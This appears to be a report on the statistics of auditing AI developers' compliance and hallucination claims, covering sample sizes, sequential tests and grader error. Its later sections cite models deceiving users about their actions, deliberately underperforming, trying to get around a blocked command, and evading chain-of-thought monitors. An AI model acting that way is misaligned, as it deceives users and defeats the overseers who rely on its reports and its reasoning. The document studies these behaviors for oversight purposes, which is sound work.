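| A reply with at least one syntax error | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| A block that does not run | 150 of 2,500 | 6% |
| A reply with at least one block that does not run | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

All four rules are reasonable, but they produce rates that differ by a factor of five. Leaving sampling error aside, the model passes the 5% threshold if the auditor looks for syntax errors and fails if the auditor runs the code. Running the code is closer to what users care about, but much of the code would need files and data that the auditor does not have. The rate also depends on the denominator. If the 1,000 replies came from a random sample of 20,000, most of which contained no Python, a company could divide the 40 replies with syntax errors by the full 20,000 and truthfully report a rate of 0.2%.

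In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) wrote four prompts for each rule they tested: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's firmest rules, those with words like "must", on 36.2% of the prompts, but it violated 70.7% of the rules at least once. Both figures are correct, so a critic could quote the larger one and OpenAI the smaller. Neither would prove that OpenAI had broken a promise about GPT-4o, because the test used a version of the Model Spec 16 months newer than the model.

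Rhodes and Singer also found that their method of extracting rules tended to drop qualifiers, which inflated the number of violations. An auditor who dropped "typically" from the sentence about code would likewise count a single syntax error as a violation.

### From test prompts to reports on real use

SpecEval, LEST, BMMS and OpenAI's evaluation all use prompts that people or models wrote for the test. They can find failures but do not estimate how often failures occur in live use. In the BMMS study, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower under pressure than on direct requests. Its overall score therefore depends on the share of prompts that apply pressure, which Rhodes and Singer set at one in four without matching it to real traffic. OpenAI's prompts are mostly simple and nonadversarial. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores are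 not weighted by importance or real-world use.

Chan, a researcher at the policy organization GovAI, proposes that developers fill this gap by regularly reporting how well their models follow their specifications after release. A developer could publish the results in separate documents, system card updates or a live dashboard, and explain how it measured adherence. It would score each part of a broad rule separately, so that a good score for expressing uncertainty could not hide a bad one for lying. Chan also wants each system card to include an evaluation of every behavior in the specification or explain why there is none. This could be useful even without good statistics, because readers would see which rules nobody had tested. Developers would also publish accounts of serious violations, including what they did to fix them.

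Chan acknowledges that a figure such as 95% adherence, or the difference between 95% and 98%, might not mean much. In the invented sample of code, changing only the counting rule moved adherence from 98% to 90%. Reports would therefore need to publish their counting rules with their results and use the same rules each time.

A more serious objection is Chan's own worry that such reporting would encourage vaguer or less complete specifications. Chan partly answers this by suggesting that developers might still work on the omitted behaviors privately and announce them once they succeed. But that would not help a parent who needs to know about a weakness today.

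A stronger reply is that vague rules are less useful to the developer too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance within the company, and engineers and graders who rely on it need rules they can apply. This argument fails if a company keeps a precise version for its staff and publishes a loose summary, but an official with subpoena power could ask for both. OpenAI also publishes a log of changes to the Model Spec, so outsiders can see when a rule disappears or a "must" becomes a "should", though not when a rule was never published.

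Developers' incentive to write vague rules depends on what happens when they report low scores. If reporting 72% adherence leads to a lawsuit, lawyers will recommend rules too vague to violate. If officials instead penalize false or missing reports, a company has less reason to weaken its rules. OpenAI published its own scores in March 2026, including the 72% for GPT-4o, and five months later Xie and colleagues could still extract 405 rules from its specification. This is mild evidence that a developer can report failures without abandoning detailed rules, but OpenAI chose the prompts itself and faced no penalty for a low score.

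## A hallucination rate of one in 100,000: how large a sample must be

A precise number can be as hard to check as a vague rule. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is something false that a model makes up. In September 2024 the company settled with Texas over that figure. According to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to Pieces in real time, and the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

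Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company stood by its rate. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations under its own system for classifying them by severity, and that the industry had no standard one.

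Neither the state's announcement nor the company's reply included the number of summaries checked or the number of severe hallucinations found, so the public has no measurement to compare with the claim. The advertised figure also lacks a unit. If it is a rate per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, as many as one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe hallucination.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the figure counts summaries and everyone agrees on what "severe" means, 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination at the claimed maximum rate. An auditor would have to work out whether the real number was above or below 54 without reading every summary.

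### A claim that 20 texts could refute

The FTC had a much easier case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado took the figure from tests by the model's original developers, students in Norway. Those tests used academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text. On a non-academic mix of human and AI-written text, the developers' best result was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's earlier press release called 53% the accuracy rate, but that figure excludes the tool's results on human writing.

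Twenty texts would probably have exposed the gap between 98% and 74.5% accuracy. In a test of that size, a detector that is right 98% of the time has a less than 1% chance of making three or more mistakes, compared with about 92% for one that is right 74.5% of the time.

According to their model card on Hugging Face, the students tested this version of the model on 3,000 research abstracts. It scored 98.2%, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. That figure was probably right for abstracts, but Workado could not have learned how well the model worked on marketing copy by testing more abstracts.

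Under the settlement, Workado may advertise its detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The students' test failed on quality because it used the wrong kind of text. Quantity is the harder requirement to meet for a claim like the one Pieces made.

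### When the auditor finds nothing

If an auditor checks n summaries and finds no severe hallucinations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is p, each summary is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so np is about 3 at the limit.

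To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs 3/n to be no more than 1/100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean summaries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an analysis of safety tests for language models, gives the exact number as 299,572. At five minutes each, comparing the summaries with patients' records would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

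Most public tests are far too small to check such claims. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so a result with no failures puts the rate below about 1 in 700, and only for prompts like those in the test. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 replies would still get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, with no failures 59% of the time.

An auditor can do this calculation before collecting any data. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on language models used as graders, labels a claim "unsupported" if the sample is too small to establish it even with no failures. If Pieces had checked 50,000 summaries and found nothing severe, its claim would still have been unsupported, because the true rate could have been 6 per 100,000.

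Requiring a clean sample also fails many honest companies. If Pieces' true rate were half its claimed ceiling, 300,000 summaries would contain 1.5 severe hallucinations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 22%. Even a company whose true rate was a tenth of its claimed ceiling would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kaur proposes choosing the sample size by weighing how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. For example, a regulator might start undecided and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator would want the evidence to shift the odds by a factor of 100 toward the lower of two possible rates. If those rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, this takes 921,028 clean outputs. However, a model with the lower rate would produce a clean sample of that size only about 1% of the time, so a regulator who required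 one would reject about 99 of every 100 models that deserved to pass.

### Who has to prove the rate

It is better to draw a larger sample and allow some violations. Suppose Pieces has to prove its claim, and passes if a sample of 1.95 million summaries contains 12 or fewer severe hallucinations. A company whose true rate is exactly one in 100,000 would average 19.5 in a sample that size and have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing. A company with half that rate would pass about 81% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets up certification of language models in a similar way, with error limits that guard against certifying an unreliable model.

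If the state has to prove the claim false, it needs fewer summaries. The earlier test of a 0.1% claim used 10,000 replies and required 16 violations. The same bar works for a claim 100 times smaller if the sample is 100 times larger, because the calculation depends almost entirely on the expected number of violations. With a million summaries, the state would wrongly reject a rate exactly at the ceiling 5% of the time and would catch a rate twice as high about 84% of the time. (With a bar of 15, about 906,000 summaries would give 80% power.)

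| Claimed ceiling | Company must have no violations | Company may have up to 12 violations | Official must find at least 16 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 replies | 1,950 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 19,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 195,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1,950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of the right verdict | 22% if the true rate is half the ceiling | 81% if the true rate is half the ceiling | 84% if the true rate is twice the ceiling |

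The sample size an official needs also depends on how far the true rate exceeds the claimed maximum. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the Pieces claim is false, the state would need about three million summaries if the true rate were 1.5 times that maximum, 300,000 if it were three times and 30,000 if it were ten times. An official who suspects that the true rate is many times the maximum can therefore start with a smaller sample.

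All these numbers assume a 5% error rate. Under the looser civil standard, if we again treat every possible rate as equally likely beforehand, a company with the burden of proof would need only about 69,000 clean summaries. But a company whose true rate was exactly at the ceiling would produce a sample that clean half the time, so hospitals might reasonably want better evidence.

Claims that compare two models need even more data. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. By the same formula, a developer claiming to have halved a rate of 1 in 100,000 would need about 3.7 million replies from each model.

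Samples of this size may be obtainable, since a court has ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. People or software would still have to grade the conversations accurately.

### Several replies from one user

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws replies one at a time from the full list. Auditors may prefer to draw whole conversations, or everything a user wrote, because a grader often needs the context. But replies to the same user tend to be alike, so such a sample is less informative than the same number of replies drawn one at a time.

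The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and applies it to language models that classify several texts by the same person. The design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies per user and r is the intraclass correlation. r is 0 if replies to the same user are no more alike than replies to different users, and 1 if replies to the same user are all the same.

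With 20 replies per user and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A million replies would give about as much information as 513,000 independent ones, and the state would need 1.95 million to keep the statistical power shown in the table. The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modeling the clustering statistically when it is substantial.

A correlation of 0.05 is large for a rare violation. Once a user has received one bad reply, each of that user's other replies has about a 5% chance of being bad, which is 5,000 times a base rate of 1 in 100,000. This could happen if something in a particular patient's record regularly caused the software to make errors. In the extreme case of r = 1, each user would receive only good replies or only bad ones. Then 300,000 clean replies to 15,000 users would count as 15,000 observations, and the upper limit would be 1 in 5,000.

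Measured correlations vary widely. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of a releasable substitute for private counselling data, found a correlation of 0.031 to 0.040 between labels in the same conversation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study measured violations of a developer's rules, so an auditor would be better off estimating r from a pilot sample.

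Drawing replies individually avoids most of the problem. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared drawing single sentences with drawing whole documents from a collection of 946 documents. Drawing single sentences did not reduce the effective sample size, while drawing whole documents reduced it by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the threshold. However, an auditor who wants to predict next month's rate still has to account for clustering, because next month's users will be different people.

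Companies' reports can obscure the unit a rate is measured in. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four of the prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2% of prompts, but users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published numbers. The responses also weren't independent, since one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its attempts.

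### Looking where violations are likely

Random sampling wastes most of the grader's time on harmless replies. If a filter can identify the risky ones, the auditor can sample more of those and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a service produced 10 million replies and its developer claims a violation rate below 1 in 100,000, meaning fewer than 100 violations. A filter marks 1% of the replies as risky. There are actually 200 violations, and the filter marked 180 of them, but the auditor doesn't know either number.

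| | Risky replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| True violations | 180 | 20 |
| Replies sampled | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Violations expected in the sample | 90 | 0.1 |
| Replies that each sampled reply represents | 2 | 198 |

Without a correction, 90 violations in 100,000 sampled replies would give an estimate 45 times the true rate. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each violation by the number of replies it represents. The 90 violations among risky replies count as 180, which gives an estimate of 1.8 per 100,000, close to the true rate of 2. About one time in ten, the auditor will also find a violation among the other replies. That reply counts as 198 violations and roughly doubles the estimate. The estimates are correct on average, but their precision depends on how well the filter works.

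This kind of sampling is much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. The estimated 180 violations among the risky replies exceed the 100 that the developer's claim allows for all 10 million, so the official doesn't need to look at the other replies. A sample of about 15,000 risky replies would give the official an 80% chance of disproving the claim. With replies drawn at random from the whole service, the official would need roughly 900,000 for the same chance.

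The developer gets no such reduction in sample size. Even if the 50,000 other replies were all clean, the rule of three would still allow up to 594 violations among the 9.9 million replies they represent. Lowering that limit to 100 would take nearly 300,000 clean replies, even if the risky group contained no violations. Engineers testing ordinary software can sometimes use a smaller sample by proving that most inputs cannot cause a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that if only 1% of the inputs remain unproven, the necessary sample is 100 times smaller. Nobody has a comparable proof for the harmless-looking 99% of a chatbot's replies.

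A developer can also make the failures more common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models given extra training to suppress a particular failure. In their main example, a small model learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, which left the true rate unknown.

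The researchers measured how this training had changed the probability the model gave to each possible next word or word fragment, then pushed those probabilities in the opposite direction until failures became common. In one batch of 1,024 outputs from the altered model, 124 failed. The researchers estimated the unaltered model's failure rate in two ways. First, they measured how quickly failures became more common as they altered the model, and extended that trend backward. Second, they reweighted each failure, so that an output the altered model produced 1,000 times as often as the unaltered model counted as one-thousandth of a failure.

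Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates the team measured directly. This would be accurate enough to expose a claim wrong by a factor of 100, but not one wrong by a factor of two. With about 1,000 graded outputs, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, but it requires the full word probabilities from both versions of the model, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. It also measures only how often the model fails on chosen prompts, so an auditor would still need a sample of real traffic to learn how often users send such prompts.

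### Stopping early

If the true hallucination rate were ten times what Pieces claimed, the state would see the problem long before it had checked a million summaries. But it can't apply the usual 5% test after every batch and stop at the first failure. Each extra test gives a true claim another chance to fail by chance, so the overall false alarm rate would rise above 5%.

Sequential tests solve this problem. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) explains a version based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim on each reply, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were exactly at the ceiling. For a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, one suitable bet doubles the money at each violation and loses about 1/100,000 of it at each clean reply. If the claim is true, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of reaching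 $20, however long the betting continues (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check after every reply and reject the claim as soon as the balance reaches $20.

Five violations in the first 40,000 summaries would turn the dollar into about $21 and end the test. If the true rate were ten times the ceiling, the test would end after fewer than 60,000 summaries on average. At twice the ceiling, it would take about 840,000, not much fewer than the 906,000 in the fixed sample. A test that also stops when the claim looks true would need roughly half a million on average, with error rates similar to the fixed sample's.

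The savings also depend on the size of the problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a service had secretly replaced a model with another of a different size from the same family. When the replacement answered 30% of queries, a betting test needed 28 queries on average, about as many as a fixed-size test. When the replacement answered all of them, the average fell to eight.

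The auditor can even change where to look as results come in. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that keep their error limits when the auditor has not chosen the subgroups or the sampling plan in advance. But even with early stopping, a company needs at least about 300,000 replies to confirm its claim, because with any smaller sample, a model exactly at the ceiling would have more than a 5% chance of producing no violations.

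### A hundred claims at once

System cards and specifications contain many claims, and an auditor who tests enough of them will reject some true ones by chance. If 100 claims are true but the actual rate for each equals the claimed maximum, tests at the 5% significance level will reject about five. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 100 claims, so that each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. For a claim of 1 in 100,000, the official would then need 23 violations in a million replies instead of 16, and the chance of catching a rate twice the ceiling would fall from 84% to about 28%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2.4 million replies. That is only around 2.6 times the sample needed for one claim, because graders can check the same replies against every rule.

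Sequential tests also require stronger evidence when there are more claims to check. With 100 claims, the balance needed to reject any one of them rises from $20 to $2,000. Bharti and colleagues show that when many claims are slightly false, auditors can do better by combining the balances than by looking only at the largest. They can average them or, if the sets of data are independent, multiply them. But the combined test shows only that at least one claim is false, and an official bringing a deception case has to identify which one.

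Suppose a company checks 100 behaviors in a sample of 300,000 replies, and each has a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000. By chance, it would find no violations for about five of them. If it advertised only those five, its counts would be accurate, but only luck would separate those behaviors from the other 95. An auditor should therefore ask how many behaviors the company measured, as well as which results it published.

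### Claims of "never"

Drug regulators have long had to decide what to conclude when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug cannot cause the effect, and recommends reporting an upper limit of 3/n for a trial of n people. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is, since a small trial gives a high limit. AI developers could do the same. A developer that found no violations in 300 replies would report a rate of "at most 1 in 100", which would show readers how little testing it had done.

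*Missing data as data* points out that checking nearly everything helps. If Pieces had checked all 5.4 million of its summaries without missing anything and found no severe hallucinations, it could truthfully have said that there had been none so far, but not that there never would be. Even if the software and the patients stayed the same, the upper limit on the rate of severe hallucinations in future summaries would be about 1 in 1.8 million.

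Random sampling is a slow way to find the one violation that would refute a "never" claim. If a violation occurs once in a million replies, an auditor would need to sample about three million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), a paper on software that turns predictions into decisions, proves that no analysis of a random sample can avoid this problem, and argues for searching where violations are likely. An auditor can do the same with filters, user complaints or deliberately difficult prompts.

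## OpenAI's published rates from live traffic and the errors of graders

The sample sizes calculated so far assume a perfect grader, but real graders make mistakes. OpenAI has published several rates from its live traffic, all based on automated grading.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of deceptive replies fell from about 4.8% with o3, an older model, to about 2.1% with GPT-5 Thinking. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares of users and messages that show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any sign of political bias. OpenAI published all of these rates without sample sizes or confidence intervals.

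| | Deception | Mental health | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Replies | Users active in a given week, and messages | Replies on any subject |
| Traffic | Conversations representative of real use, with o3 and a near-final GPT-5 Thinking | ChatGPT production traffic | A representative sample of ChatGPT production traffic |
| Grader | Automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Automated detection, using OpenAI's own categories | GPT-5 Thinking |
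| Published validation | 81% of flags were right, and the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases, on an internal dataset | No error rates for the detector | Comparison with model answers, but no error rates |

### Deceptive replies

OpenAI calls a reply deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a search the model never ran. The monitor looks for this in the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The total includes both minor and serious cases. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category because it more often left out citations its instructions required, although in many of these cases it had nothing relevant to cite.

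The published rate later rose to 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both figures, which come from live trials before release. If the monitor and the definitions stayed the same, GPT-5.1 was deceptive more than three times as often as GPT-5, and a customer who assumed that the 2.1% figure still applied would have greatly underestimated the rate.

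The live rate fell by about four-fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rates in two laboratory tests rose. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the deception rate went from 17.6% to 25.6%. In the other test, OpenAI asked the models about images it had removed and demanded answers in a strict format. GPT-5.1 made up an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. Prompts like these are presumably uncommon in ordinary use, so both sets of numbers can be right.

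### Users in distress

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates describe ChatGPT's users and do not measure how often ChatGPT commits violations. They show how many people a violation could hurt. About 1,500 of every million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overcount them.

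OpenAI claims that an October 2025 update made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the updated model would fail ten times as often in the first case as in the second.

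On deliberately difficult test conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8% for psychosis and mania, from 23% to 9% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic, so they cannot serve as the missing starting rates.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two reviewers who each called a random fifth of the replies undesirable would agree 68% of the time, so this agreement may be only slightly better than chance. The reviewers were judging ChatGPT's replies, so their agreement doesn't measure how well OpenAI's system detects users in distress.

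### Political bias

OpenAI looks for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without good reason. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply for bias from 0 to 1. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the cutoff for "signs of political bias" must be higher than zero. OpenAI did not publish the cutoff, and a higher one would produce a lower rate from the same replies.

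The rate also looks small because its denominator includes replies about recipes, homework and broken code. A rate of 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones if one reply in 100 were about politics, and 10% if only one in 1,000 were. A voter who asks ChatGPT about an election would want to know the rate for political replies.

OpenAI excluded behavior tied to web search from its evaluation, so it did not measure bias in the choice of sources. The method also judges one reply at a time, so a model that slightly favored one party in every answer could pass each time. A reader would see the pattern only by comparing thousands of replies.

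### Newer figures

OpenAI's 2026 system cards contain more numbers of this kind, but many are forecasts made by replaying old conversations through a new model. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that graders would mark about 0.056% of turns as potential harassment violations. Both figures exclude the effect of other safeguards around the model. OpenAI warned that its GPT-5.5 estimates sometimes contain significant biases, which makes the four decimal places in the earlier figure hard to trust. Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% of monitored completions covers only internal traffic.

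### Why rare violations are easy to overcount

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate it reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true violation rate is 0.01%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million replies, it would produce roughly these results:

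| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The grader's flags give a rate of about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. OpenAI similarly notes in a footnote to its mental-health figures that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

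Grader errors can cause a developer's true claim to be rejected. In the earlier test of a claimed ceiling of 0.1%, an official needed 16 violations in 10,000 replies to reject the claim. A developer whose true rate was half the ceiling would almost never reach 16 with a perfect grader, but with this grader it would average 14.5 flags and fail about 38% of the time.

A detector's errors can distort the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a user is counted as being in distress if any of their messages is flagged. If 0.01% of all messages were flagged, as in OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, 90% of those flags would be right. But false flags fall on users almost at random, while real ones cluster in the conversations of a few people. If everyone sent 35 messages a week, about 0.035% of users would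 receive a false flag, which is half of the 0.07% that OpenAI published. OpenAI has not explained how it calculates the share of users from flagged messages, so the real error could be much smaller or larger.

An auditor who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

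Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or 0.01%, which is the correct rate. But the result is reliable only if the specificity is known very precisely. An auditor who believed it was 99.91% instead of 99.9% would get about 0.02%, twice the true rate, and one who believed it was 99.89% would get a rate slightly below zero. People would have to label about 1.5 million acceptable replies to measure the false-flag rate precisely enough to estimate the true rate to within half its value.

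The correction works better for common behaviors such as deception. OpenAI published a precision of 81% (the share of flags that are right) and a recall, or sensitivity, of 84%. Multiplying each observed rate by the precision and dividing by the recall gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking, so false flags and missed cases nearly cancel out.

But this assumes that the monitor was as precise on live traffic as on OpenAI's internal dataset, and precision depends on how common deception is. If half the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, 81% precision would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share in live use, where it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies in total. So either much less than half of the dataset was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than those in live traffic.

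If 5% of the dataset was deceptive and the monitor produced false flags at the same rate in live use, the corrected rates would be about 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The improvement would then be larger than OpenAI claimed, because a constant rate of false flags adds a similar amount to both models' measured rates and hides part of the difference between them.

### When the grader misses violations

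A grader with low sensitivity, by contrast, makes the reported rate too low. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches only 30% of violations but wrongly flags just one acceptable reply in 100,000. It would report about 0.03%, so a developer's false claim of "under 0.05%" would appear to be true. Checking the flagged replies would not expose the problem, because about 97% of them would be actual violations.

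In the political-bias claim, the more likely error is that the grader missed biased replies. If the grader flagged under 0.01% of replies, its false flags were also under 0.01% of replies, so its specificity on that traffic was very high. Its sensitivity is unknown. If it caught half of the biased replies, the true rate could be nearly 0.02%, and if it caught a tenth, nearly 0.1%.

The monitor's sensitivity can also change between models, which makes a comparison misleading. A model whose chain of thought reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Lower sensitivity could explain the whole fall in deception from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking only if it had dropped from 84% to about 37%, assuming no false flags. That is unlikely, because OpenAI found in tests that GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's. The later fall to 1.6% is less certain, because OpenAI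 reported in an April 2026 addition to the GPT-5.2 card that GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking, and that the monitor missed many more cases of deliberate underperformance.

In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor was a little less than half as likely to catch serious misbehavior by Astra as by Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

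Other evidence suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. In an OpenAI test where an automated safety check had just blocked one of the model's commands, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. The test measured what the models did, so Astra could not have scored better merely by writing less revealing notes.

Developers rarely have enough known violations to measure sensitivity well. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected 21 internal transcripts that its staff had rated as serious misbehavior and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor caught 97.6%. Repeated runs don't increase the number of cases, and even a perfect score on 21 random cases would show only that sensitivity was above about 87%. If the monitor had helped find the transcripts, the score would also be too high, because the set would leave out the cases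 it missed.

On 63 borderline cases, the monitor's sensitivity was 69%. OpenAI then simulated unknown kinds of misbehavior by removing each known kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% at least the next rating down. A monitor that does very well on familiar violations can therefore do badly on new ones.

### Checking the grader with people

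The basic remedy is for people to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. Checking the flagged replies takes little work. In the example with 1,090 flags, reviewers who read 300 of them would find about 25 real violations and could estimate that the full set contained between 60 and 130. They could also read all 1,090.

Checking the unflagged replies takes much more reading. The 998,910 in the example contain ten violations, so reviewers who read a random 1,000 would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, they could say only that the grader had missed no more than about 3,000. Lowering that limit to 90 would require reading about 33,000 replies. Reviewers can find missed violations faster by starting with replies that the grader scored just below the cutoff. OpenAI says that its reviewers mainly read transcripts with the two highest severity ratings, and that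 it is developing ways to send them unusual cases with lower ratings. Reviewers still need the random sample, because the grader may have rated a bad reply as perfect.

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines a large number of machine labels with a small number of human ones. The auditor runs the grader on everything, has people label a random subset, and uses the difference between the two sets of labels in the subset to correct the overall rate:

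estimated rate = machine rate in the full sample + (human rate − machine rate) in the subset

Suppose the grader flags 5% of 100,000 replies. People then read a random 1,000, including 50 that the grader flagged. They confirm 44 of those flags and find two violations that the grader missed, for a total of 46. The grader has overcounted by four in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 4.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 percentage points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an interval of 1.3 points either way, and it would take about 5,000 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate.

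The correction works even if the grader is biased, and the auditor doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity. But the subset that people label must be random, and their labels must be correct.

The method helps much less when violations are very rare. With a true rate of 0.01% and the grader from the earlier example, false flags add so much noise that the estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version of the method solves this by giving unreliable machine labels less weight, but here it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%. An auditor would do better to oversample the flagged replies and correct for the oversampling, as in the earlier example of a filter for risky replies.

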